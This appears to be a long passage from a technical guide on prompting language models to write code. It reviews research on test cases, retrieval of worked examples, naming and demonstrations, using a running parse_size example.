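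The choice of test case in a prompt can matter more than the number of test cases. Xu and colleagues measured how adding a single test case changed the perplexity of the correct solution. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to each token of a text, so a lower value means that the model is more likely to write that text. For CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion weights, the perplexity of the correct program was 3.21 with no test case, 3.15 with the median test case, and 1.76 with the best one. The best test case raised the average probability of each correct token from about 0.31 to 0.57.

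The best test cases had inputs that exercised the function. For a function that finds prime factors, the most helpful was `factorize(1000) == [2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5]` and the least helpful was `factorize(83) == [83]`. A function that only puts its input in a list would also pass the second test. Similarly, `parse_size("0MB") == 0` would be a poor choice because it holds for any definition of a megabyte, while "2.5MB" tests both the decimal point and the unit.

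Finding the best test case in this way requires the correct program, which a user doesn't have. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried ranking test cases by how unlikely the model found them, on the theory that a surprising test case gives the model more information. This raised CodeLlama's pass@1 by five to six points on average on a harder version of HumanEval. The benefit of adding more test cases levelled off after about six, and prompts with ten took about twice as long to process as prompts with none.

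### What a repeat of the experiment found

In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, the two input-output pairs alone raised GPT-4o's score by about four points. Rudyk and colleagues reran that comparison with six models. They removed tasks with faulty pairs or unusable answers, which left 195, and recalculated the original scores for those tasks.

| GPT-4o, same 195 tasks | Plain description | With two input-output pairs | Gain |
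|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 47.7% | 51.6% | 3.9 points |
| Replication | 42.3% | 43.6% | 1.3 points |

The pairs helped in both experiments, but the gain was two thirds smaller in the second. The plain prompt also scored 5.4 points lower there, with the same tasks and nominally the same model. Rudyk and colleagues reached GPT-4o through a different service and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, but they do not attribute the drop to a specific cause.

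The unexplained difference between the two laboratories' results was larger than the effect both were measuring. A gain of 1.3 points on 195 tasks is two or three tasks. In the replication's three runs with the plain prompt, GPT-4o solved 84, 83 and 81 tasks, so the score varied between runs by about as much as it changed when the pairs were added. Comparing scores from separate studies is therefore a poor way to choose between two prompts that differ by a few points.

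The gains also differed between models. These are the average numbers of tasks solved per run in the replication, out of 195:

| Model | Plain description | With two input-output pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 75.0 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 88.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 |

The benefit was smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, as one would expect if better models need less help. The larger Mistral model benefited more than the smaller one, but it has about 17 times as many weights and is hardly its successor. The pairs made Qwen2's results worse in all three runs. The replication left out the signature, which had helped most, so it provides no new evidence about that addition.

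### Programs that fit only the visible tests

A test case in the prompt gives the model something to copy. The Woodall-number program that Austin and colleagues found, described in the first section, is an extreme case of this copying. Such programs become more common when the prompt has no description. For a function that adds 17 to its input, Fu and colleagues gave the results for 17, 35 and −21 in the prompt. Llama 2 wrote a program with three `if` statements, one for each of those inputs, that returned 0 otherwise. All six models sometimes wrote programs like this. With three test cases and no description, GPT-4o-mini satisfied the visible tests for 49 percent of the functions, but after further rounds it had the intended function for only 26 percent.

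A program can also follow a sensible but wrong rule. One MBPP problem is to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The three tests use strings such as "hello", in which the character appears at most twice. Every solution the model produced deleted all occurrences and passed the tests. A test string with more than two occurrences, such as "hellolloll", would have exposed the mistake.

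The team's tougher tests, also described in the first section, cut the number of solved problems from 33 to 29, which suggests that about 12 percent of solutions counted as correct are wrong. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 27 percent. The estimate also comes from a 2021 model and a benchmark with only three tests per problem.

The file-size function has a trap of this kind. A natural way to write it is to convert the number to floating point, multiply by the unit and drop the fraction. This correctly gives 2,500,000 for "2.5MB", but it gives 1,004 instead of 1,005 for "1.005KB", because a computer stores 1.005 as a binary fraction that is slightly too small. The second test case in the precise prompt catches this error, and the line about exact decimal arithmetic gives the reason for the test.

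### Constraints and edge cases

Constraints are the rules that a program must obey on every input, including unusual ones. They are also what people most often leave out, and an experiment by Onagh and Nayebi gives an idea of the consequences. The researchers asked 72 people trained in software requirements to write one of two Python programs with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One program suggested free times for a meeting, and the other checked whether a set of resource requests could be met. The task descriptions were deliberately vague. For example, the description of the meeting program mentioned "typical working hours" without specifying them.

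A third of the participants could prompt as they liked. Another third filled in a short template before prompting, giving the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The last third filled in a longer template that also asked for properties that must always hold, behaviour the program must not show, edge cases, and rules for choosing between equally valid results. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

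Compared with free prompting, the short template reduced test failures by 8.7 percent and the long one by 47.2 percent. Both templates had a heading for constraints, so a general request to list them evidently did little. Headings for particular kinds of constraint led people to make decisions they would otherwise have left to the model. Failures in which the program broke a rule that should always hold fell by 66.1 percent.

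The study's design partly explains the size of the effect. The researchers wrote the hidden tests from the task description and from rules they considered plausible for such a program, then grouped them under categories much like the headings of the long template. Participants who had to think about tie-breaking therefore did better on tests of tie-breaking. In ordinary work, though, users also find out later that they had expectations they never wrote down, and the headings are a decent checklist for finding them earlier.

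The long template also helped people judge their programs more accurately. Participants without it overestimated how many hidden tests their programs would pass by about 23 percentage points, while those who used it were more cautious, even though their programs were better. When the researchers then added a requirement that no Friday meeting start after 15:00, more programs from the long-template group lost some behaviour that had worked before, but each lost less.

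The constraints in the `parse_size` prompt cover exact arithmetic, malformed input and the use of libraries. Naming the error for malformed input matters because callers have to catch it. An instruction to "handle errors gracefully" could produce a function that returns 0, returns nothing, or prints a message. Unlike `parse_size`, which is small, the settings-file library also needs a rule for choosing between valid results, because a file can set the same option twice.

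### Plain text, JSON, YAML or Markdown

The layout of a specification seems to matter much less than its content. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, converted the HumanEval prompts into JSON and YAML, two notations for structured data, and into Markdown, a simple markup for headings and tables, without changing the wording. For a fifth version, counting the original prompts, a small Mistral model rewrote the descriptions to make them clearer. GPT-4o answered each prompt ten times, which gave 8,200 answers in all.

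| Version of the prompt | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% |
| Markdown | 89.0% |
| Original | 88.6% |
| YAML | 87.3% |
| Rewritten by a small model | 74.8% |

The gap between JSON and the original prompts is about two and a half problems out of 164, which is too small to justify converting prompts to JSON. The rewritten prompts did significantly worse, with GPT-4o failing all ten attempts on 18.3 percent of them, compared with 3.7 percent of the originals. The most likely explanation is that the small model changed or dropped requirements when it rewrote the prompts. After a model polishes a specification, it is worth checking that every requirement is still there and unchanged.

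In a one-shot prompt, formatting is more useful for separating the worked example from the request, as the two matching "Task" lines do in the `parse_size` prompt.

### When the worked example and the specification disagree

A specification can contradict itself. Thureck and colleagues noticed that two of HumanEval's 164 problems show test cases that do not match the signature above them. In a one-shot prompt, the worked example can also contradict the specification without anyone noticing.

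The precise prompt requires a `ValueError` for an empty string or a missing unit. But `parse_duration("")` and `parse_duration("90")` both return 0, because the loop adds a number to the total only when it reaches a unit. A model that imitates this code closely will write a `parse_size` that accepts bad input without raising an error.

No experiment here directly tests whether a model follows the worked example or the specification when they describe different tasks. The closest evidence comes from models that fill a gap in existing code. In *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025), the code around one gap suggested checking whether `n` equals 2, while a comment asked for 3. The base model wrote 2, but after it was trained to follow instructions it wrote 3. The paper shows five such cases, too few to measure how often this happens. In *Lost in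 the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), a larger comparison of base models and their instruction-trained versions, instruction training generally made models better at completing functions described in comments but worse at filling gaps from the surrounding code alone.

Both results suggest that today's chat models, all of which have had such training, will favour the written request. But the code in those experiments belonged to the same program as the gap, and a worked example may influence the model more strongly because it demonstrates how to answer. The Java experiments in the previous section give reason for caution, since fixed worked examples still did harm even with a rule to keep to the requested signature.

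The safest course is to remove the conflict. Two lines before the last line of `parse_duration` bring it into agreement with the request:

```
    if number or not text:
        raise ValueError(text)
```

The function now rejects an empty string and a number without a unit. An unknown unit still raises a `KeyError` because the table lookup fails, so that case needs the same fix. If the worked example comes from a codebase that the user can't change, the prompt should state the difference ("unlike the function above, raise ValueError for an empty string") and include a test case for that input. The hidden tests should cover it too, since a model that copied the old behaviour would otherwise pass.

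## Choosing the worked example

The two lines added to `parse_duration` stop it from contradicting the request, but the user could also have shown a different solved task. The choice of task mattered a great deal, at least with older models. Austin and colleagues set aside ten MBPP problems as worked examples, drew different sets from them at random, and tested their largest model with each set. The model solved about 60 percent of the test problems with the best set and far fewer with many others, although all ten examples came from the same benchmark.

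The sets also differed in which problems they helped with. With one of them, the model solved 19 problems that it never solved with the best set. When the team counted every problem the model had solved with any of the sets, the total rose from 298 problems (59.6 percent) to 332 (66.4 percent). Some of this gain comes from extra attempts, because the model wrote 80 programs per problem for each set. Another 80 attempts with the best set would probably have solved a few more problems.

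From reading the output, the team had the impression that short prompts worked best, with compact worked examples that call external libraries. Poor sets of examples often led to long, repetitive programs, and very long prompts left too little room in the model's 512-token window. Today's largest windows are more than a thousand times that size, so a single worked example no longer has to be short to save room.

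### The options

For `parse_size`, the easiest choice is a generic worked example, such as a function that reverses a string, because the user can write it once and put it before every request. `parse_duration` is more similar to `parse_size`, since it also turns text into a number. The example can come from a public collection or from the project that the new function will join. It can be a full version with comments and checks or a compact one, and its variables can have descriptive names or single letters.

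Picking a new worked example for each request requires a collection of solved tasks and a way to search it. In *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2023) tested how much the search helps. They gave Codex 500 short Python requests from Stack Overflow, each with four worked examples, and counted an answer as right only if it was identical to the reference answer. Codex got 16.0 percent right when every request came with the same four randomly chosen examples, 17.0 percent when the four came from different clusters of tasks, and 18.5 percent when software picked the four most similar tasks for each request.

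The gain from searching was about a dozen answers out of 500, on a measure that marks many correct programs wrong. The gain was much larger for repairing short pieces of faulty code, where exact matches rose from 10.4 to 30.5 percent. Using varied examples in a fixed set also made the results depend less on luck, but a one-shot prompt has only one example.

### Searching by words

The search method that did best in that experiment is BM25, which compares the words of the new description with the words of each stored one. It adds up a score for every word the two share:

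score = sum of idf × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL/A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the stored description, L is the length of that description, and A is the average length in the collection. The constant k, often around 1.5, limits the credit for repeating a word, and b, often around 0.75, limits the credit for being long. The weight idf is higher for rarer words. If n of the N stored descriptions contain the word, idf = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). In an invented collection of 400 tasks, a word like "convert" that occurs in 100 descriptions has a weight of 1.38, while a word like "bytes" that occurs in three has a weight of 4.74.

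BM25 can choose a poor example for `parse_size`. The request shares "convert", "such as" and "whole number" with `parse_duration`, but BM25 gives those words little weight because they are common in a library of converters. The request also shares "file", "size" and "bytes" with a task such as "return the size of a file in bytes". BM25 would probably rank that task first, even though its solution gets the number from the operating system and parses nothing.

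BM25 can also return several tasks that teach the same thing. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe a request for a function that finds lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The three best matches all showed how to call Python's `re.search`, and only the fourth contained a pattern for lowercase letters. Their prompting method, AceCoder, therefore takes the 20 best matches and chooses three of them. It scores each match by how much of the request's wording it covers, counting single words and runs of up to four. After each pick, it gives less weight to the wording already covered, so the next pick tends to add something different.

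The team added these steps one at a time to prompts for CodeGeeX, a model with 13 billion weights. With three random worked examples, the model solved 20.4 percent of 500 MBPP problems at the first attempt. BM25 raised this to 24.0 percent, and the second step raised it to 24.9 percent. Adding test cases to the worked examples, so that the model wrote its own test cases before the code, raised it to 26.7 percent. On the Java version of the benchmark, the corresponding scores were 16.6, 23.4, 25.0 and 28.4 percent. Most of the gain came from BM25 search alone, which suits one-shot prompts because a single worked example has nothing to duplicate.

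### Searching by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with related meanings get similar lists, so a search can find a related task even if it shares no words with the request. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as a vector. It multiplies the paired numbers, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.

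Embeddings didn't help in the Stack Overflow experiment, where three embedding models produced exact matches 16.0 to 16.3 percent of the time, no better than random choice. They do better when the collection consists of code, as in the whole-project experiment described below.

### Selection by the model's own probabilities

Both kinds of search rely on the assumption that a similar task is a helpful one. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model-Aware In-Context Learning for Code Generation*, tested helpfulness more directly with a method called LAIL, which uses the probabilities that a model gives to a program already known to be correct.

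1. Take a solved task from the collection, and use BM25 to find the 50 other tasks most similar to it.
2. Put one of the 50 in the prompt as a worked example, followed by the description of the solved task.
3. Compute the probability the model gives to each token of the known correct program, and average the logarithms of these probabilities.
4. Repeat this for the rest of the 50. Label the five with the highest averages as helpful and the five with the lowest as unhelpful.
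5. Do the same for every task in the collection, then train an embedding model so that a task's description lies close to the descriptions of its helpful worked examples and far from the others.
6. For a new request, pick the tasks whose descriptions lie closest to it.

The average in the third step is the negative logarithm of perplexity, the measure that Xu and colleagues used for test cases. An average of −0.5 means a typical token probability of about 0.61. The last step needs no correct program, so the method works on requests that nobody has solved yet.

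One request in the study was to check whether a number is greater than all the elements of an array, which requires looping through the array. BM25 picked tasks about Armstrong numbers and parallel lines because their descriptions also contained "check whether" and "given". LAIL picked, among others, a task to find the difference between the largest and smallest values in an array, which shares less wording with the request but needs the same loop.

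The table shows pass@1 in percent for a GPT-3.5 model on MBPP and its Java and C++ versions.

| Worked examples | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 44.8 | 21.9 |
| Random | 43.0 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 47.4 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| Embeddings (GraphCodeBERT) | 49.2 | 50.3 | 52.6 |
| LAIL | 50.6 | 53.1 | 54.7 |

In Python and C++, including any worked example made by far the largest difference, probably because the zero-shot prompt contained only the problem description. LAIL beat random choice by 5 to 8 points but the best simple search by only 1 to 2. In Python, that smaller lead is about seven problems out of 500. A retriever trained on one model's probabilities also worked for other models, including ChatGPT, whose probabilities were not available. A retriever trained on C++ did not work well for Python.

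All this is too much work for one prompt, but someone with three or four candidate worked examples and a few solved tasks can do a small version. They can use an open model that reports token probabilities to see which candidate makes the known solutions most probable.

### Solved problems that resemble the new one

The models in these studies are from 2023 or earlier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, tested the same kinds of search on four models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. The first set of tasks was 362 LeetCode puzzles, practice interview questions that describe everything the program must do. The second set was 1,427 repository-level tasks from DevEval, a benchmark built from 115 real Python projects, where the new function often has to use code from elsewhere in the project.

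For each task, the software retrieved five documents and placed the most similar one last, next to the request. For LeetCode the documents were other questions with correct solutions, and for DevEval they were functions, methods and classes from the project. The researchers removed each task's own answer from both collections. The table shows pass@1 in percent, with LeetCode answers in Python.

| Model | LeetCode, nothing added | LeetCode, BM25 | LeetCode, same algorithm | DevEval, nothing added | DevEval, random code | DevEval, BM25 | DevEval, embeddings |
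|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8 | 40.3 | 40.9 | 14.9 | 16.2 | 25.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4 | 34.5 | 31.2 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 18.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3 | 55.0 | 55.3 | 15.2 | 16.8 | 26.7 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 30.9 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 20.1 | 23.4 |

On LeetCode, no search method gave a statistically significant improvement for any model, in Python or Java. Even examples that LeetCode labels with the same algorithm as the target question did not help. Qwen2.5-7B's solve rate was seven percentage points lower with these examples than with none, but the significance tests were only for improvements, so they cannot confirm the loss.

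The researchers also checked whether the models were using the solved problems at all. They measured how similar the answers were to the retrieved solutions, with and without those solutions in the prompt, using CodeBLEU, a score that compares the wording, syntax and data flow of two programs. Including the solutions did not make the answers more similar to them (p ≥ 0.99 throughout). A p-value that high in a test for an increase suggests that similarity, if anything, fell. The models may have used the solved problems in other ways, but they did not copy their code.

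The difference from the 2023 results may come from the tasks as much as the models. A worked example from MBPP can show conventions that a one-sentence description leaves out, such as whether functions return lists or strings, whereas a LeetCode question already includes sample inputs and outputs. The study also used five retrieved problems rather than one. A single well-chosen example would distract a model less than five, but it would also contain less that could help, and the study does not test which effect is larger.

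### Code from the same project

The pattern was reversed on DevEval. Qwen2.5-32B solved 525 tasks with code that an embedding search found in the same project, up from 217, but only 239 with five random snippets. Every model improved significantly with every search method.

Li and colleagues read failed attempts to find out what the retrieved code supplied. In one case, Qwen2.5-32B left out a required prefix when building an identifier string. A retrieved test showed two complete identifiers, and with these in the prompt the model wrote the function correctly. In another, the model had used a class that did not exist, and a neighbouring method in the prompt showed how the project accesses the real one. Other failures involved namespaces, the prefixes that tell Python which module a name belongs to. Models called the right function without its prefix, or copied a function of the same name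 from another module.

The researchers then supplied this information deliberately. For 586 tasks with at least two tests, they added one test to the BM25 results, along with the names of the functions and variables that the correct solution uses. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 19.6 to 27.7 percent and Qwen2.5-32B's from 22.2 to 28.7 percent, close to the scores with embeddings. Adding namespaces raised the scores of GPT-4o-mini and the Qwen models by another 1 to 4 points. On LeetCode, adding the function and variable names made no difference, since they are either standard functions that the models have learned or local names that can be anything.

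We can learn less about worked examples from these results than the study's title suggests. The embedding searches found 52 to 67 percent of the tests for the requested function, while BM25 found 2 percent. These tests are part of the specification, and someone adding a function to a project often has none yet, so they should expect a smaller gain than the table shows.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, separated these ingredients more cleanly by comparing three additions to the request: the text above the new function in its own file, the project functions that the correct solution calls, and the five snippets most similar to the solution. The team used the correct solution to find the functions and the similar code, so they tested each addition under the best possible conditions. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's pass@1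 in percent on two repository-level benchmarks.

| Added to the request | CoderEval | RepoExec |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3 | 16.6 |
| Similar code | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| The file so far | 30.4 | 29.0 |
| Functions to call | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| The file so far and functions to call | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| All three | 19.6 | 29.9 |

Similar code alone added almost nothing, and adding it to the other two cut the CoderEval score nearly in half. The team's explanation is that a project often has no function that does a similar job, so the search returns the nearest match, which misleads the model.

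Taken with the DevEval results, this suggests that code from the same project helps when it contains something the new function needs, such as a function to call or a format to follow, and that similarity to the new function is not enough. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) describes a case in which the five most similar snippets missed code that the function depended on, and proposes a method that starts from a few likely functions and follows their dependencies. *ProjAgent* (2026) also argues that retrieved code must be useful for writing the function, not just related in meaning.

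### Names

Li and colleagues also altered the code in the prompt to see which of its features mattered. They replaced variable names with `var0`, `var1` and so on, did the same to function names, removed indentation, or turned `for` loops into `while` loops. Meaningful names mattered most. The table shows pass@1 in percent, with LeetCode answers in Python.

| Model | LeetCode, original names | LeetCode, all names numbered | DevEval, original names | DevEval, all names numbered |
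|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.5 | 58.3 | 37.9 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 55.5 | 24.7 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.6 | 89.2 | 36.8 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 63.5 | 42.5 | 26.7 | 16.3 |

The largest loss, 31 points for Qwen2.5-7B, came on LeetCode, where the prompt contained the correct solution to the question itself. The researchers chose this setup because similar problems had not helped. The LeetCode columns therefore measure how well a model recognises and reuses an answer after its names are removed. A worked example for a different task gives the model no answer to reuse, so the names in it may matter much less.

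The DevEval columns use ordinary retrieved code, which is closer to real use, and show losses of 7 to 12 points. Part of this loss occurs because the model cannot call a project function by its real name if the prompt shows it as `function3`, which is a separate problem from readability. Numbering only the variables and arguments caused losses of 4 to 10 points, which is a better estimate of how much clear names help.

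On LeetCode in Python, short conventional variable names worked as well as the originals or better, while names of about three words lowered scores by 2 to 9 points. On DevEval, having a model rename the variables lowered every score, whichever naming style it used. Common but irrelevant names were generally worse than `var0`. By contrast, stripping the indentation from the LeetCode solutions changed the Python scores by about 4 points at most. A user should therefore keep the names in code from their own project, and replace a variable called `x` or `tmp2` in code from elsewhere.

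### Specialised libraries

A worked example can also make code look right without making it work. In *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation*, Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen (2026) tried to adapt two very small models, StarCoder-1B and DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, to particular Python libraries. GPT-4o wrote about 21,000 exercises with solutions for each of three areas: general Python, the machine-learning library Scikit-learn, and the image-processing library OpenCV, at a total cost of about $374. The team then compared prompting with three fixed worked examples, prompting with three examples retrieved by embedding, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

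On 152 Scikit-learn tasks, worked examples lowered pass@1 for both StarCoder and DeepSeekCoder. StarCoder scored 13.2 percent with no help, 3.9 percent with fixed worked examples, 4.6 percent with retrieved ones and 20.4 percent after fine-tuning. DeepSeekCoder scored 32.9, 28.9, 29.6 and 33.9 percent under the same four conditions. The worked examples still made both models' code more similar to the reference solutions, with StarCoder's average cosine similarity rising from 0.63 to 0.75 when the examples were retrieved.

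One likely reason is that the exercises were scripts about imagined professional situations, with long comments, while the benchmark required functions that pass tests. On general Python, worked examples raised DeepSeekCoder's score from 30.5 to about 39 percent, slightly more than fine-tuning did, but lowered StarCoder's. The OpenCV results are too noisy to use because that benchmark has only ten tasks. Results from models this small are also a poor guide to how current models behave. Still, the study gives a reason not to judge a worked example by whether the output resembles the house style.

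### A better worked example for `parse_size`

These findings favour a task that needs the same technique as `parse_size`, in compact code with clear names. The original `parse_duration` is about the right task, but it reads its input one character at a time, which is an awkward way to handle "2.5MB". A table called `seconds` that holds conversion factors is also slightly misleading. A rewritten version checks the whole input against a pattern first:

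```
import re

# Task: convert a duration such as "1h30m" to a whole number of seconds.
# Raise ValueError for any other input, including an empty string.
# Test: parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400
def parse_duration(text: str) -> int:
    seconds_per_unit = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}
    if not re.fullmatch(r"(\d+[hms])+", text):
        raise ValueError(f"not a duration: {text!r}")
    parts = re.findall(r"(\d+)([hms])", text)
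    return sum(int(count) * seconds_per_unit[unit] for count, unit in parts)
```

Unlike the two added lines, this version also raises `ValueError` for an unknown unit. It demonstrates `re.fullmatch`, which works equally well for `parse_size`. Current models can already use `re.fullmatch`, so the rewrite is more likely to affect the style of the answer than its correctness.

The settings-file library offers a more valuable kind of worked example. Suppose it already has a helper, `split_quantity`, that separates a number from its unit. A model has no way of knowing this. A function from the library that uses the helper supplies its name, its module and the way to call it:

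```
from settings.text import split_quantity

# split_quantity("1.5 CM") returns (Decimal("1.5"), "cm").
# It raises ValueError if the text is not a positive number and a unit.

# Task: convert a length such as "1.5 cm" to a whole number of micrometres.
# Test: parse_length("1.5 cm") == 15000
def parse_length(text: str) -> int:
    micrometres_per_unit = {"mm": 1000, "cm": 10000, "m": 1000000}
    amount, unit = split_quantity(text)
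    if unit not in micrometres_per_unit:
        raise ValueError(f"unknown unit: {text!r}")
    return int(amount * micrometres_per_unit[unit])
```

`parse_size` now needs little more than a new table of units, and the helper handles exact decimal arithmetic, spaces and capital letters. The specification's line "Use only the standard library" would rule out the helper, so it should become "Use only the standard library and `split_quantity`". According to its comment, the helper accepts only positive numbers, so the specification also has to define whether "0MB" is an error or zero bytes.

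If no function in the project uses the helper yet, the import line and the two comments about `split_quantity` can go into the prompt on their own. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, listing the functions to call raised scores even without similar code in the prompt.

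## What the model copies from the example

Listing functions by name works because names are among the things a model copies most readily from its prompt. A model also copies a worked example's format, libraries, division into functions and, to a lesser extent, length. It copies the method of solution much less reliably, as the LeetCode results of Li and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggest.

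The rewritten `parse_duration` has features that belong in `parse_size` and others that do not:

| Feature of `parse_duration` | What `parse_size` should do with it |
|---|---|
| A bare function with type hints and no explanation around it | Keep it |
| `re.fullmatch` on the whole input, then a `ValueError` | Keep it |
| A table of units with a descriptive name | Keep the idea, change the name and contents |
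| `\d+` and `int` for the number | Change them, because sizes can have decimals |
| One lower-case letter per unit | Change to B, KB, MB and GB in either case |
| Several numbers with units, added together | Drop it, because a size has only one |

The worked example doesn't show how the top half of the table differs from the bottom half, so the model has to infer the difference from the specification. This is a good reason to describe the input format in words.

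### Surface form and structure

The best-known evidence that demonstrations (solved cases in a prompt) work through their surface form comes from classification and multiple-choice tasks, not code. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Each prompt contained 16 solved cases. Replacing the correct answers with random ones, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative", lowered nearly every model's scores by 5 points or less. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

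Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the texts in the demonstrations with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Demonstrations without labels were no better overall than an empty prompt. On this account, the model already knows how to do the task, and demonstrations mainly show it what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out.

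This fits much of what worked examples do for code, since a current model doesn't need the `parse_duration` example to learn how to parse text. But a program gives the model much more to copy than a label of a word or two, including names, library calls and a structure. Min and colleagues didn't test anything like pairing a description with the wrong program.

Newer evidence shows demonstrations can do more than this. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used a puzzle with a hidden map. Fruits sit on the squares of a grid, and the prompt lists them in the order a random walk visits them. The prompt then gives several pairs, each a fruit and the fruit two squares to its right, followed by one fruit whose partner the model must name. Each demonstration is a complete puzzle with its answer. The fruits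 are in different places each time, so a model can't simply copy an answer.

Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, up to 32, for three Qwen3 models on all five kinds of grid. The researchers trained a simple probe to predict from a model's internal numbers which fruits were neighbours. The probe did equally well with and without demonstrations, so the models had built a map of the neighbours either way, and the demonstrations made them use it. Compared with erasing something random of the same size, erasing the map hurt the answers more with 16 demonstrations than with none, and the difference was significant in 12 of 15 comparisons.

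Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random fruits, unlike in the experiment by Min and colleagues. The likely reason is that the model can judge sentiment using knowledge in its weights, but can get the map only from the prompt.

Part of the gain came from a shortcut, ruling out fruits that could not be the answer. On a 16-square grid, the six pairs and the final fruit rule out 13 fruits, so a model can guess among the remaining three. Matsutani and colleagues therefore shuffled the walk in the final puzzle, which destroys the map but still allows elimination. The Qwen3 models did almost as well on the shuffled puzzle as on the intact one. Three stronger closed models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, did clearly worse, so they had been using the map. GPT-6.1-Terra, which had to answer without reasoning first,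 scored over 80 percent with 32 demonstrations on the intact puzzle.

A private helper such as `split_quantity` is like the map in this respect, so a worked example that calls the helper might teach the model to use such helpers as well as which name to type. This extrapolates from fruit puzzles, and the closed models were given 0, 2, 8 or 32 demonstrations, never just one.

### Short code by demonstration and by directive

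Length is a feature that many users would like to control, because models tend to write more code than a task needs. Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, compared demonstrations with written directives as ways to get shorter programs. The task was a Python command-line tool that reads a folder of CSV files (tables stored as plain text), checks for required columns, calculates three statistics and saves them. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only the system prompt varied:

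- The control prompt was empty.
- The directives asked for minimal code, with no defensive checks unless required and no docstrings (descriptions inside functions) unless a function's purpose was unclear. They ended with "Write the minimum code that works."
- The demonstrations were two very short functions presented as good code.
- The combined prompt contained both the directives and the two functions.

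Bohr generated 40 programs with each prompt, then gave each program back to the model and asked it to improve the code's readability, maintainability and error handling.

| System prompt | Tokens in the first version | Tokens added in the revision | Growth | Functions and classes with docstrings, first version | Functions per file, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,560 | 266 | 10% | 99.6% | 3.2 |
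| Demonstrations | 2,036 | 268 | 13% | 99.5% | 4.4 |
| Directives | 1,113 | 175 | 16% | 37.9% | 2.0 |
| Combined | 759 | 126 | 17% | 28.0% | 2.2 |

Demonstrations shortened the first version by a fifth, directives cut it by more than half, and the two together cut it by 70 percent. Of the 320 programs, 317 passed the test. But the test ran each program on a five-row file and accepted any saved result or printed summary, so it could not catch wrong statistics.

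Both demonstration functions were tiny, and the programs the model wrote after seeing them had more functions per file than the control programs. Neither function had a docstring, but the model still documented nearly everything. It seems to copy features that are present in a demonstration more readily than the absence of a feature, so someone who wants code without docstrings should ask for that explicitly.

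The demonstrations also contained part of the answer, because one of the two functions calculated the three statistics that the tool needed. This could have shortened the programs even if the model had ignored the style, so the effect of the style alone may be smaller than a fifth.

The demonstrations' influence faded in the revision. Programs written after them were still about 520 tokens shorter than the control programs, but only because they had started shorter. Both groups grew by almost exactly the same amount. Bohr concludes that directives keep working as a program expands, while demonstrations shape only the first version.

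In proportion to their size, though, the programs written under directives grew more than the others. The fairer measure depends on what the revision required. A tool that reads the same files needs roughly the same error handling however long it is, which favours counting tokens, as Bohr does. The evidence that directives shorten the first version more is strong, but the evidence that they last longer is fairly weak, because the study covers only one model, one task and one revision.

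For the settings-file library, this suggests using the worked example to show the form of a function and stating rules about length or comments in words. Repeating those rules with each request for changes takes little effort.

### Leftover names

The simplest sign of bad copying is a name that doesn't belong in the new program. Austin and colleagues noticed that failed programs often referred to something from a worked example, such as a data structure created there. They didn't count these cases. Their model dates from 2021, so the fault is probably rarer now.

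A lookup copied into an answer to the `parse_size` request would look like `seconds_per_unit[unit]`. That table exists only inside `parse_duration`, so Python would stop with a `NameError`. If the worked example had defined the table outside the function, the lookup would instead fail with a `KeyError` for "MB". When two functions share a unit, using the wrong table may not raise an error. A `parse_length` function that used the duration table would read "3m" as three minutes and return 180 instead of 3,000,000 micrometres.

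Imports can cause similar trouble. `import re` appears above the worked example, so the model may use `re` in its answer without importing it. The program then works in the same file as the worked example but fails in a separate one.

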